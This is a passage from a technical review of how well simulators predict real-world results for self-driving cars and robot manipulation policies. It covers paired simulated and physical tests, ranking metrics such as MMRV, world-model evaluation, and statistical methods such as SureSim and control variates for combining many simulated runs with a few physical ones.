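They applied both to four track runs. To remove the staging errors, they simulated each run again five times using the pedestrian's recorded movements. The Skorokhod distance between the real and simulated drives was 5.1 to 10.9, larger than the simulator's own variation of 1.1 to 3.7 among the repeated simulations. The simulated car visibly turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope properly. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not yet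 accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

A small difference in trajectory can change the verdict if the car is close to the limit. In one run of the second failing case, the car came within 2.44 metres of the pedestrian, and another 7 centimetres would have made the run safe. A large difference doesn't always change the verdict. All five runs of the second marginal case passed, as the simulation had, even though the distances differed by 11 metres.

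A test may also fail in simulation and on the track for different reasons. From the track recordings, the team traced the collision in the first failing case to Apollo's perception, which missed the pedestrian for at least a second. They attributed the other unsafe run of the same case to the planner, which kept switching between yielding and overtaking. An engineer who knew only that the case failed in both settings could fix one fault and leave the other.

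### Adding real parts to a simulated test

In the model-car experiments of Lambertenghi and colleagues, test results changed as physical parts replaced simulated ones. Their neural network failed a test in pure simulation that it always passed in reality. A second system, with separate perception and planning software, always passed a test in pure simulation but failed it half the time on the real car.

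The team then ran both systems on the real car while feeding it simulated sensor data, a form of vehicle-in-the-loop testing. This removed the simulator's large steering errors, because the real car did the steering, but the verdicts still disagreed. The neural network again failed all five runs. The other system now failed two of eight runs, but it hit a different obstacle from the one it had hit in reality and left the track in a different place. The team would have missed these differences if it had looked only at the steering measurements.

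In a third set-up, called mixed reality, the car used its real sensors, and software inserted virtual objects into the sensor data. The number of failures now matched the real-world result in every test. The neural network passed all five runs on the first track and failed all three in the unfamiliar room, while the other system failed four of eight.

In this experiment, the similarity between simulated and real trajectories predicted fairly well whether the test verdicts would agree. The number of failures matched when the average Fréchet distance from the real drives was 0.84 metres or less, and differed when it was 1.37 metres or more. This relationship is partly automatic, because a car that crashes halfway round has a very different path from one that finishes. A threshold from a model car on an indoor track is also weak evidence about a full-size car on a motorway.

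*Cam2Sim* (2026) reports a similar benefit from more realistic sensor data without including a physical car in the simulation. The researchers rebuilt a real scene from camera images and ran the driving software on that reconstruction instead of ordinary simulator graphics. This brought the simulated car's path closer to the real car's. They ran each setting only three times and call the results preliminary.

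### When simulators disagree with one another

Physical tests are slow, so some researchers check one simulator against another. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes lane-keeping software driving a 70-metre simulated road with three bends. The same software stayed in its lane in one simulator, Udacity, but left it in two others, Donkey and BeamNG.

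In tests of three lane-keeping systems, an average of only 47% of the failures that researchers found by searching in a single simulator also occurred in other simulators. The share rose to 70% when they searched in two simulators at once and favoured tests on which both agreed. It was 65% when they ran two separate searches and merged the results.

Sorokin and colleagues call a failure "valid" if it recurs across simulators, because they assume that such a failure reflects a real defect in the driving software. They did not test this assumption on a physical car. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that agreement between simulators does not establish agreement with reality, and that researchers still need to study how shared dependencies affect the result. Two simulators may use the same physics engine or leave out the same mechanism. With the six-legged robot described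 earlier, the policy that scored best in a second simulator fell over in reality.

Disagreement between simulators is more informative than agreement. If two simulators repeatedly produce opposite results on the same test, at least one must be wrong, and engineers can learn this without running the test on a track. They still need a physical run to find out which one.

### Starting from the road

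Engineers can also build a pair in the opposite order, recording a real drive and then recreating it in simulation. *Sim2Val* (2025) describes taking events from road tests, replaying the first two seconds of each recording and then letting the simulation run in closed loop for eight more. The researchers compared the outcome with what the real car had done and used such pairs to correct statistical estimates, as a later section explains. This approach needs no track or dummy, but it covers only events that the car has already encountered, and few of those are dangerous.

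Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, uses this approach to validate its simulator, Waabi World. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, the company's own account, reports a "realism score" of 99.7%. Waabi recreates a real drive in simulation, runs the same software release in closed loop, and calculates

$$\text{realism score} = (1 - \text{average relative distance}) \times 100,$$

where the distance is between the truck's real and simulated trajectories.

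Urtasun, who founded Waabi, makes a good argument for comparing individual drives rather than overall statistics. A simulated truck might brake hard as often as the real one, but the simulated truck might be braking for pedestrians who aren't there and the real one for pieces of shredded tyre that aren't there. The statistics would match, but the simulator would be useless for finding the fault.

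The score is hard to interpret because it depends on what "relative" means. If it means relative to the distance driven, a truck that covers 600 metres in 20 seconds could be 1.8 metres out on average and still score 99.7%, even though a truck 2.6 metres wide in a 3.7-metre lane has only about half a metre to spare on each side. A different definition could make the same score much more impressive.

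Waabi also describes the 99.7% as an average, so a few drives could have had large errors. Urtasun's five published examples score between 99.0% and 99.8%, and all show lane changes or merges that went well. She does not give the number of paired tests or say how often the simulated and real tests gave the same verdict. The score, which comes from a company with an interest in the result, is therefore evidence that the simulator reproduces ordinary driving, but it doesn't show that a simulated near miss would also be a near miss on the road.

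### What 235 studies leave unproven

Published research has focused on improving simulators rather than finding out which of their errors matter. In the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 179 of the 235 studies (76%) proposed a way to reduce the reality gap, and the other 56 aimed only to measure it. Fifteen of the studies that proposed a remedy without measuring the gap did not substantively evaluate whether the remedy worked. An improvement over an older simulator also doesn't show that the remaining error is small enough.

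Many studies compared simulation with something real, but the comparison was often partial. For example, a recording of real traffic is enough to check a simulated camera image, but not closed-loop driving. Only 50 studies used a reference that combined a physical experiment with real surroundings, sensing and vehicle control.

Of the 61 studies that used more than one of the four families of metrics mentioned earlier, nine used at least three, including three that used all four. Even those three may not have traced an error from one level to the next. To show that an error matters, researchers would have to establish that it changes how the car drives and that the changed driving alters the verdict. The review's data do not show how many studies did both.

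None of the 235 studies treated localisation, the car's estimate of its own position, as a main aspect of the gap, alone or in combination, although seven included it among their more specific research targets. Experiments can easily bypass localisation. In the model-car tests, for example, cameras around the track measured the car's position to within a millimetre and supplied it to the planning software, so the tests could not have revealed a failure caused by a drifting satellite signal.

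Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to publish sets of paired tests with counts for all four combinations of simulated and physical verdicts, separately for routine cases and those near the limit. A developer could then see how often a test that passes in simulation fails on the physical system, and whether a better simulator reduces that number. Some companies may already have such counts, but the review covered only peer-reviewed work published in English since 2018, so it would have missed any paired tests that developers did not publish.

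## Testing whether simulated scores predict real robot performance

Paired tests show whether a simulator gets individual cases right. In robot manipulation tasks such as grasping, placing and folding, researchers more often test whether it ranks policies correctly. They run several policies both in simulation and on a physical robot, then check whether those with higher simulated scores also do better on the robot. If simulation reliably picks out the best few, a lab with many candidate policies can test only those on the robot. This saves time because someone usually has to put the objects back by hand after every physical attempt.

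### Four measures of agreement

Suppose engineers test $N$ policies, and policy $i$ scores $S_i$ in simulation and $R_i$ on the robot. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}},$$

where $\bar S$ and $\bar R$ are the average scores. It equals 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship and −1 if they lie on a falling line. The Spearman rank correlation, $\rho$, is the same calculation applied to the policies' ranks instead of their scores, so it equals 1 whenever simulation and the robot give the same order.

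Spearman correlation ignores how much a ranking mistake costs. Swapping two policies that succeed 80% and 79% of the time hardly matters, but swapping policies at 80% and 40% does. Li, Hsu and colleagues therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) in 2024, along with SIMPLER, a set of simulated manipulation tests:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big].$$

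The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the worst misranking, measured by the difference in real-world performance between the two policies, and then averages these values over all policies. A simulator that makes no ranking mistakes has an MMRV of 0.

These three measures don't show whether the simulated scores are too high. For that, researchers use the mean bias error, which Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, define as

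$$\text{MBE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (S_i-R_i).$$

A positive value means the simulator overestimates performance on average. Here are all four measures for two made-up simulators and the same three policies.

| | Real score | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Policy 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Policy 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Pearson $r$ | | 0.80 | 1 |
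| Spearman $\rho$ | | 0.50 | 1 |
| MMRV | | 0.13 | 0 |
| Mean bias error | | +0.05 | +0.15 |

Simulator A puts policies 2 and 3 in the wrong order. Their real scores differ by 0.2, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.13. Simulator B adds 0.15 to every real score, which leaves the order and spacing unchanged, so its correlations are 1 and its MMRV is 0.

Suppose a company releases any policy that scores at least 0.7. With Simulator B, policy 2 scores 0.75 and is released, even though it succeeds only 60% of the time on the robot. Simulator A's scores lead to the right release decision for all three policies, despite their worse correlation.

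### Results from physics simulators

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three physics-based simulators, including SIMPLER, against the same physical robot. The researchers tested five vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, on nine tabletop tasks. They changed the tests in four ways and ran 20 simulated and five physical attempts for each policy, task and type of change. The table gives the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates.

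| What the researchers changed | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting and image quality | 0.241 | 0.701 | 0.672 |
| Positions of objects | 0.858 | 0.420 | 0.865 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.987 | 0.086 | 0.722 |
| Objects the policy had not seen | 0.814 | Not tested | 0.882 |
| Average | 0.725 | 0.402 | 0.785 |

REALM has the best average. VLA-Arena's average of 0.725 is misleading, because that simulator predicted real performance almost perfectly for reworded instructions but poorly for visual changes. SIMPLER's average isn't quite comparable with the others, since it leaves out unfamiliar objects and two of the nine tasks.

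The differences matter less if a team only wants to know which policy is best. REALM and VLA-Arena both ranked the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ first under all four types of change. On the real robot, $\pi_{0.5}$ came first under three of them, and GR00T N1.7 came first under visual changes. Both simulators therefore picked the best policy in three of the four cases, the same result as always choosing $\pi_{0.5}$.

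Some of the remaining disagreement may come from chance variation in the physical tests. REALM's average MMRV was 0.030, so a policy's worst misranking involved a real difference of about 3 percentage points on average. Each real score rests on about 45 attempts, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 15 points either way for a policy that succeeds half the time, so it is hard to tell whether REALM or the robot test ranked those pairs wrongly. SIMPLER's MMRV of 0.226 for reworded instructions is harder to attribute to chance.

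The researchers also checked whether the policies had the same weaknesses in simulation as on the robot. For each policy, they rated every type of change from 0 (the least damaging) to 1 (the most damaging). On the robot, unfamiliar objects averaged 1.00 and moved objects 0.68. REALM gave 1.00 and 0.64, but VLA-Arena gave 0.30 and 1.00. A team using VLA-Arena to decide what to fix would have worked on object positions when unfamiliar objects were the bigger problem. The researchers conclude that simulators with realistic failure patterns also rank policies better, though their evidence comes from only three simulators.

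To improve the correlation, they briefly fine-tune each policy on demonstrations recorded in the simulator before scoring it there. A policy trained on real images may do badly in simulation partly because simulated images differ from those it was trained on, and fine-tuning should reduce that effect. In REALM, fine-tuning raised the average Pearson correlation from 0.785 to 0.878 and the Spearman correlation from 0.700 to 0.875.

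Fine-tuning worked best with ten demonstrations per task. With 20, the pattern of weaknesses in simulation matched the real robot's less closely than with no demonstrations. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to the simulated tasks. Some policies also did worse at stacking cubes after fine-tuning. The researchers accept this because they wanted a more informative score, not a better policy.

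### Averages that hide disagreements

In *WorldComposer*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real scores for a physics-based simulator that builds its scenes from 360-degree photographs. They compared four learning methods on three tasks (setting out tableware, opening a microwave and folding cloth) at four levels of difficulty, from familiar conditions to a new scene with a new object. Each simulated score comes from 100 trials and each real one from 20.

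The simulator ranked the methods well. When scores were averaged over the three tasks, simulation and the robot gave the same order at three of the four levels. At the fourth, the only difference was a tie in the simulated scores.

The 0.91 comes from 16 of these averages. Lu and colleagues also published the 48 individual scores behind them, and the correlation across those is about 0.80. The drop comes partly from noise, because 20 physical trials give only a rough success rate, and partly from systematic errors that the averaging hides. The simulator's scores were about 19 percentage points too high for folding cloth and 13 points too low for opening the microwave. These errors nearly cancel, leaving an overall mean bias of about 1 point.

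For cloth, the simulated score was higher than the real one in all 16 combinations of method and difficulty. In the most extreme case, the SmolVLA policy folded the cloth in 38% of simulated trials and 5% of real ones (one of 20). One possible cause is that the software picks a simulated cloth from a library by appearance, and cloths that look alike can differ in stiffness and friction.

Errors of this size would affect release decisions. If the pass mark were 50%, 28 of the 48 combinations would pass in simulation, but eight of those 28 scored below 50% on the robot. Five of the eight involved cloth. A few of the eight scored close enough to 50% that chance could explain the failure, but a developer who knew only that $r$ was 0.91 would probably not expect more than a quarter of the simulated passes to fail on the robot.

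The simulated and real scores also appear to come from separately trained policies, since the researchers describe 100 demonstrations per task for the simulated experiments and 50 human-guided ones for the robot. If so, the result shows that the simulator can rank learning methods, but it is weaker evidence that the simulator can predict how a particular trained network will perform.

### Results from world models

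*RoboWorld* reports a correlation of 0.989, the highest from a world model. The comparison uses RoboArena, a public leaderboard that ranks policies by their performance on real robots. The researchers ran eight policies inside the world model, starting from the first camera images of real RoboArena episodes, and produced 4,186 videos. GPT-4o then graded each video from 0 to 5. The policies' average grades had a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with their leaderboard scores.

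The grading scheme contributed to this result. It awards points for partial progress, even when the world model breaks down partway through. For example, if an object falls apart as the robot touches it, the attempt earns 3 points. The researchers argue that pass-or-fail grading would penalize the policy for the world model's mistakes, which seems fair. With plain success rates, the Pearson correlation was 0.901.

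GPT-4o also grades leniently. On about 100 videos that people graded too, its grades averaged about one point higher than theirs. The researchers say it still captures the relative trends, and grading with a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a correlation of 0.944. GPT-4o's leniency does little harm to a ranking if it raises every policy's grade equally. But a grade of 3.5 out of 5 does not translate into a success rate, so a company could not compare it with a requirement that the robot succeed 95% of the time.

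In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained smaller world models, one per task, on about 600 recorded episodes each. They evaluated four types of policy, at several stages of training, on four tasks from 20 starting positions each. Simulated and real scores rose together on all four tasks, though the simulated scores were slightly too high on three of them. The researchers argue that the simulator is still useful because a policy that does substantially better in simulation is likely to do better on the robot.

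Zbinden and colleagues at NVIDIA and Johns Hopkins University applied the method to surgery. They adapted a general video model to a surgical robot and tested three policies on tasks such as picking up a needle and tying a knot. The policies made ten physical attempts per task. The researchers then simulated each attempt three times, starting from its first image and using different random seeds, because a world model can generate a different video each time.

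They report a strong correlation for tasks on a practice pad and describe their results for removing a pig's gallbladder as preliminary. Ten attempts per task leave a lot of uncertainty. If a policy succeeds in seven, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 35% to 93%. For the gallbladder tasks, the researchers took the real scores from an earlier study and ran no new physical trials.

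### Physics simulators compared with world models

The 0.989 and 0.785 figures come from different policies, tasks and scoring systems, so they don't show that world models predict real performance better than physics simulators. A fair comparison would run the same policies on the same tasks in both kinds of simulator and on the robot.

World models are more practical than physics simulators when the physics is hard to write down. Zbinden and colleagues point out that a physics simulator needs explicit material properties for every tissue, while their model learns from recordings of surgery how tissue deforms. Setting up a scene also takes less manual work, since a world model can start from a photograph. In Wang and colleagues' work, one person took about six hours to record the training data for each task.

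But a world model's predictions depend on what its training recordings cover. Wang and colleagues drew their 20 starting positions from the range in the model's training data, so their results provide little evidence about how the model would handle an unusual arrangement. The surgical recordings on the practice pad included failed attempts, but the gallbladder recordings contained only successes and recoveries, so a model trained on them may have trouble predicting failures.

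Errors are easier to investigate in a physics simulator than in a world model. Engineers can read the exact position of a simulated cup to decide whether it is on the plate, while a world model produces only video, which a person or another model has to judge. Unlike a world model, a physics simulator also has settings such as friction that engineers can change one at a time before rerunning the test. Zhou and colleagues traced false contacts to a single constant this way.

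### How much a handful of policies can show

With so few policies, even a high correlation can be imprecise. A standard approximation that treats the policies as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.94 to 0.998 for *RoboWorld*'s 0.989, and about 0.54 to 0.98 for the 0.901 based on plain success rates. With five policies, a simulator that ranked them at random would reach a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for REALM's 0.700 because it is an average over four types of change, but all four use the same five policies, so the results are not fully independent.

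The correlation also depends on how much the policies differ from one another. If the simulator's errors are unrelated to the real scores, then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_e^2}},$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the real scores and $\sigma_e$ is that of the errors. Suppose $\sigma_e$ is 5 percentage points. If the policies range from hopeless to excellent, with a $\sigma_R$ of 25 points, $r$ is 0.98. If they are all about equally good, with a $\sigma_R$ of 5 points, the same simulator has an $r$ of 0.71.

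Researchers can therefore raise the correlation by including some weak policies. Wang and colleagues included partly trained versions of their policies, which are usually weaker than the finished ones. That is reasonable if the aim is to decide when to stop training. Choosing between two finished policies with similar success rates is harder, and the correlation across the whole group will overstate how useful the simulator is for that choice.

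Researchers can also inflate the correlation by adjusting the method until it matches the real results. In *RoboWorld*, plain success rates gave a Spearman correlation of 0.922. The 0-to-5 scheme gave 0.862 when the grader used the robot's wrist camera to judge success, and 0.970 when it used that camera only to spot errors in the world model. All three figures come from the same eight policies. The researchers had good reason to adopt the last version, since the wrist view contains the most errors, but repeating the comparison on new policies would show how much of the improvement holds for them.

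The choice of ten demonstrations in the fine-tuning recipe has the same weakness, because the researchers compared different numbers of demonstrations against the same real results they used to report the improvement. A simple safeguard is to choose the method using one group of policies and report the correlation on another.

### Policies and settings outside the comparison

A correlation between simulated and real scores may not hold beyond the policies and conditions tested. Results from SIMPLER's simulated tests correlated with real-robot results in its designers' experiments. The fine-tuning recipe paper tested SIMPLER with newer policies and its own robot and tasks, and found an average correlation of only 0.402. The paper cautions that its own results cover one robot and tabletop tasks, and should not be treated as a definitive ranking of simulators.

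*RoboWorld* extrapolates further, to settings such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a nuclear facility. The researchers used an image editor to place the robot in these settings, then ran the policies in the world model from the edited images. The scores correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard, and the researchers suggest that the method could support safe evaluation before deployment in such places.

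The evidence for this is weak because no robot ran in any of the eight settings. The result shows that changing the background hardly affected the world model's ranking, but not that the ranking would be right in a real mine, where dust might obscure one policy's camera more than another's. If real conditions did change the order of the policies, a high correlation with the ordinary leaderboard would mean that the world model had failed to predict the change.

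Policies trained in a simulator also need separate validation. Wang and colleagues trained the policies in their correlation study on real recordings. They also used the world model to generate training data, and robots trained on that data did about as well as robots trained on real data. But a policy trained on generated data may learn to rely on the world model's errors, and the same model would then tend to score the policy too highly. A high correlation for policies trained on real data can't rule this out.

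### Choosing a policy and certifying one

Ranking requires less accuracy than certification because errors that affect every policy equally cancel out. Write each simulated score as the real score plus an error, $S_i = R_i + e_i$. If policy 1 is really better than policy 2, the simulator gets their order right when

$$R_1 - R_2 > e_2 - e_1.$$

Only the difference between the two errors matters. Now suppose a policy must have a real success rate of at least $\tau$ before release. A policy that passes in simulation meets the requirement only if

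$$S_i - \tau \ge e_i,$$

so here the whole error counts. Simulator B had the same error of 0.15 for every policy, which made it perfect for ranking and unsafe for deciding whether to release policy 2.

In the *WorldComposer* results, the simulator's error varied with the task and the learning method, so engineers could not correct it by measuring it once and subtracting it. Averaged over all tasks and levels, simulated scores were 9 to 10 percentage points too high for the two weakest methods and about 10 points too low for the strongest. Subtracting the overall bias of 1 point would barely change any of these errors.

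Engineers who want to certify a policy therefore need physical trials of that policy on the tasks it will perform. For surgery, Zbinden and colleagues call real-world evaluation "essential as a final validation step" and propose using simulation to choose which policies reach it. Physical and simulated trials can also be combined. Methods such as SureSim, explained in the next section, use a few physical trials to correct the average from many simulated runs.

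A success rate is also a narrow basis for certification, even if it is accurate. Dropping a needle on the practice pad and tearing tissue would both count as failures, so two policies with the same score could differ greatly in how often they tear tissue.

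## Combining many simulated tests with a few physical ones

A team preparing to certify a policy usually has thousands of simulated results and a few dozen physical ones. Before combining them, the team needs to check whether they are compatible, because a difference could be due to chance or to an error in the simulator.

### Telling a conflict from chance

Suppose a policy completes 10,000 simulated runs without a failure and then fails two of 50 physical runs. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in 10,000 is $(1-p)^{10000}$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.0003, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate from the simulated runs is about 0.03%.

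If the physical runs also failed at that rate, the chance of at least two failures in 50 would be

$$1-(1-p)^{50}-50\,p\,(1-p)^{49} \approx 0.00011,$$

or about 1 in 9,000. Chance is a poor explanation, so the simulation almost certainly does not represent those physical runs.

This calculation favors the simulator because it uses the highest failure rate that the simulated results allow. Fisher's exact test doesn't require choosing a rate. If simulated and physical runs were equally likely to fail, every pair of the 10,050 runs would be equally likely to be the two failures. The chance that both were physical would then be (50/10,050) × (49/10,049), or about 1 in 41,000. The test also works when some simulated runs fail.

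Both calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the simulated and physical cases come from the same mix of conditions. If one loose camera cable caused both failures, they are closer to a single failure, and the chance of that is about 1.5%. If the engineers chose the 50 physical cases because they were hard, a higher failure rate is to be expected. Repeating the test for many kinds of scenario also produces false conflicts. With 100 kinds and the usual 5% threshold, up to five would appear by chance on average.

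Finding no conflict between simulation and a few physical tests is weak evidence that they agree. A policy that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of completing 50 physical runs without a failure. Fifty clean runs show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5.8%, which is almost 200 times the limit from simulation.

### Why pooling hides the conflict

The simplest way to combine the results is to count all the runs together. Two failures in 10,050 runs give a failure rate of 0.02%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002% to 0.07%. The physical runs alone give 4%, with an interval from 0.5% to 14%. The intervals don't overlap, so pooling seems to rule out every failure rate that the physical runs support.

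Pooling goes wrong because it gives a simulated run the same weight as a physical one. Another 90,000 clean simulated runs would lower the pooled rate to 0.002%, although nobody would have learned anything new about the robot.

### Correcting the simulated average

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method that uses the physical runs to measure the simulator's average error and then removes that error from the simulated average. SureSim applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many predictions with a few real measurements.

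Let $Y$ be the policy's real score on a test case, between 0 and 1, and let $f$ be its simulated score on the same case. The average real score over all the conditions of interest is

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[Y-f].$$

This is true however bad the simulator is, because the two $f$ terms cancel. The first term needs only simulation, and the second needs paired tests. With $n$ paired tests and $N$ extra simulated ones, the estimate is

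$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i),$$

where the first $n$ cases are the paired ones. The second sum is the correction, or "rectifier".

Suppose a policy averages 0.85 over all its simulated tests. On the paired cases, it averages 0.82 in simulation and 0.70 on the robot. The estimate is then 0.85 + (0.70 − 0.82) = 0.73.

The estimate is higher than the physical average of 0.70 because the paired cases seem to have been harder than usual. The policy scored 0.82 on them in simulation, compared with 0.85 overall, so the physical tests probably understate its performance by about 0.03.

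With enough extra simulations, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction, whose variance is $\text{Var}(Y-f)/n$. Physical tests alone give an average with variance $\text{Var}(Y)/n$. Simulation therefore helps only if

$$\text{Var}(Y-f) < \text{Var}(Y).$$

The simulator's errors are a problem only if they vary from case to case. If it scored every case exactly 0.12 too high, one pair of real and simulated scores would be enough to measure the error. If real and simulated scores are equally spread out, the condition amounts to a correlation above 0.5 between the paired scores.

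In the first section's example of 100 paired tests, using the simulator would more than double the variance of the estimate. The policy failed ten tests in simulation and ten different ones on the machine, so the average correction is zero. But the differences between paired results have a variance of 0.20, compared with 0.09 for the physical results.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the technique, includes two cases in which real data alone did better. In an analysis of deforestation, using a weak prediction model raised the number of measurements needed to reach a conclusion from 35 to 40. In an analysis of proteins, the predictions were good, but there were only 1,000 extra predictions, and the number of measurements needed rose from 652 to 869.

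### What SureSim saved on a real robot

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used software to make a 3D model of each from one photograph. For the extra simulations, they took more than 2,100 other objects from an existing digital library.

They evaluated two policies. One, a diffusion policy, generates movements by refining random noise and was trained only to pick up a tomato. The other, $\pi_0$, is a general vision-language-action policy fine-tuned on seven objects. They scored each attempt by how far it got, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp and 1 for completing the task.

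The researchers took two steps to make the paired scores more alike, neither of which required more physical tests. They used the same random seed in simulation and on the robot, because both policies involve some randomness. They also simulated each physical starting position 20 times, shifting the object slightly within a 2-centimetre square, and averaged the scores.

The table gives the results for 60 paired evaluations, averaged over 100 random selections from the data.

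| | Diffusion policy | $\pi_0$, four starting positions | $\pi_0$, three easier positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between paired scores | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Average real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Average simulated score on the same cases | 0.188 | 0.820 | 0.932 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of the differences | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Physical evaluations saved | Over 25% | Over 20% | None |

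For the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160. Getting an interval that narrow from physical evaluations alone would have required about 80 of them instead of 60. Each evaluation of this policy averaged the results of five attempts with one object, so the 60 physical evaluations still took 300 attempts.

Reducing the number of physical runs by a quarter is useful but modest. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that measuring one success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 physical runs. A quarter fewer would still leave about 75 runs to test one policy under one set of conditions.

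In the third experiment, simulation gave no benefit because the simulator did not predict which cases would go wrong. Its average score was only about 5 points from the real average, slightly closer than for the diffusion policy. But Badithela and colleagues measure the gap by how much the differences between paired simulated and real scores vary, and here those differences varied more than the real scores did. The robot succeeded almost every time from the three easier positions, so there was little variation to predict, and the simulator's errors added more noise than its predictions removed.

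The choice of extra objects also affects the estimate. In the experiment with four starting positions, $\pi_0$ averaged 0.820 in simulation on models of the real objects but 0.772 on the library objects. SureSim's formula therefore gives an estimate of about 0.78, even though the robot averaged 0.825 on the real objects. The lower estimate is right only if the library represents the objects the robot will meet better than the real collection does. SureSim's guarantee requires the real and library objects to come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues say that no large enough collection of matched real and digital objects exists, so they had to approximate this.

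Despite these limits, other researchers use the same combination of paired tests and extra simulations in MetaFine, a set of robot manipulation tests described in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026).

### Giving a weak simulator less weight

SureSim's correction uses the simulated score at full weight, which adds noise when the simulator predicts poorly. *Sim2Val* multiplies it by a number $\beta$ first. This is the method of control variates, which reduces the uncertainty in one average by using a related quantity that is cheaper to measure. With $n$ pairs and $N$ extra simulated scores $f'_j$, the estimate is

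$$\hat\mu_{\text{CV}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-\beta f_i) + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f'_j.$$

If $\beta$ is 0, this is just the physical average. If $\beta$ is 1, it is a form of prediction-powered inference. For any fixed $\beta$ the simulated terms cancel on average, so the estimate remains unbiased. Its variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\text{Var}(Y)-2\beta\,\text{Cov}(Y,f)+\beta^2\,\text{Var}(f)\Big]+\frac{\beta^2}{N}\text{Var}(f),$$

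where $\text{Cov}(Y,f)$, the covariance, measures how far real and simulated scores rise and fall together. Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives the best weight,

$$\beta^* = \frac{N}{N+n}\cdot\frac{\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{\text{Var}(f)},$$

and substituting it back gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu_{\text{CV}}) = \frac{\text{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. Since $n$ physical tests alone give a variance of $\text{Var}(Y)/n$, the pairs and extra simulations together are worth

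$$n_{\text{eq}} = \frac{n}{1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2}$$

physical tests. The table shows what this means for 100 pairs.

| Correlation | Worth with 900 extra simulated tests | Worth with unlimited simulated tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 369 physical tests | 526 |
| 0.6 | 148 | 156 |
| 0.3 | 109 | 110 |

Because the formula squares the correlation, a moderately good simulator helps much less than a very good one. With a correlation of 0.3, even unlimited simulation helps only as much as ten more physical tests would. A team in that position would do better to run those ten tests or improve the simulator.

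The best $\beta$ can never make the estimate worse, because setting $\beta$ to 0 ignores the simulator. But engineers have to estimate $\beta$ from the same few pairs, and a bad value can make the result worse than ignoring the simulator would. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked out when this happens for PPI++, a closely related method, in *No Free Lunch*. For normally distributed data and $n$ pairs, the simulated and physical scores must have a correlation of at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$ for the simulator to help. The threshold is 0.10 with 100 pairs but 0.35 with ten, so a simulator with a correlation of 0.3 would improve the estimate slightly in the first case and make it worse in the second.

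### How 138 road events matched 807

*Sim2Val* tested the method on recorded drives through intersections to estimate how close the car came, on average, to another vehicle. It used 138 paired events and 781 with simulated results only.

The extra simulations reduced the variance of this estimate by 82.9%. Reaching the same variance with physical data alone would have taken 807 events, almost six times as many as were used. (The 807 follows from the variances in the paper. The reported correlation of 0.995 would give about 870.) For drives on curved roads, the variance fell by 69.5%.

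These savings are much larger than SureSim's because the correlation was higher. A higher correlation is plausible for ordinary driving because a simulation that starts from a recording has the same road and nearby cars, and the closest distance depends heavily on both, whereas a robot's grasp can succeed or fail because of a few millimetres.

The method did much worse on a four-legged robot that followed speed commands. With 200 pairs and 400 extra simulations, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3%. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. Training on 50 of the pairs raised the correlation to 0.62, but those pairs could no longer be used for the estimate, and the variance fell by only 6%.

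The paper equates a similar reduction, achieved with 40 training pairs, to 38% more physical tests. That seems too high, because variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so a 6% reduction is worth about a dozen tests beyond the original 200. The 38% figure appears not to account for the training pairs.

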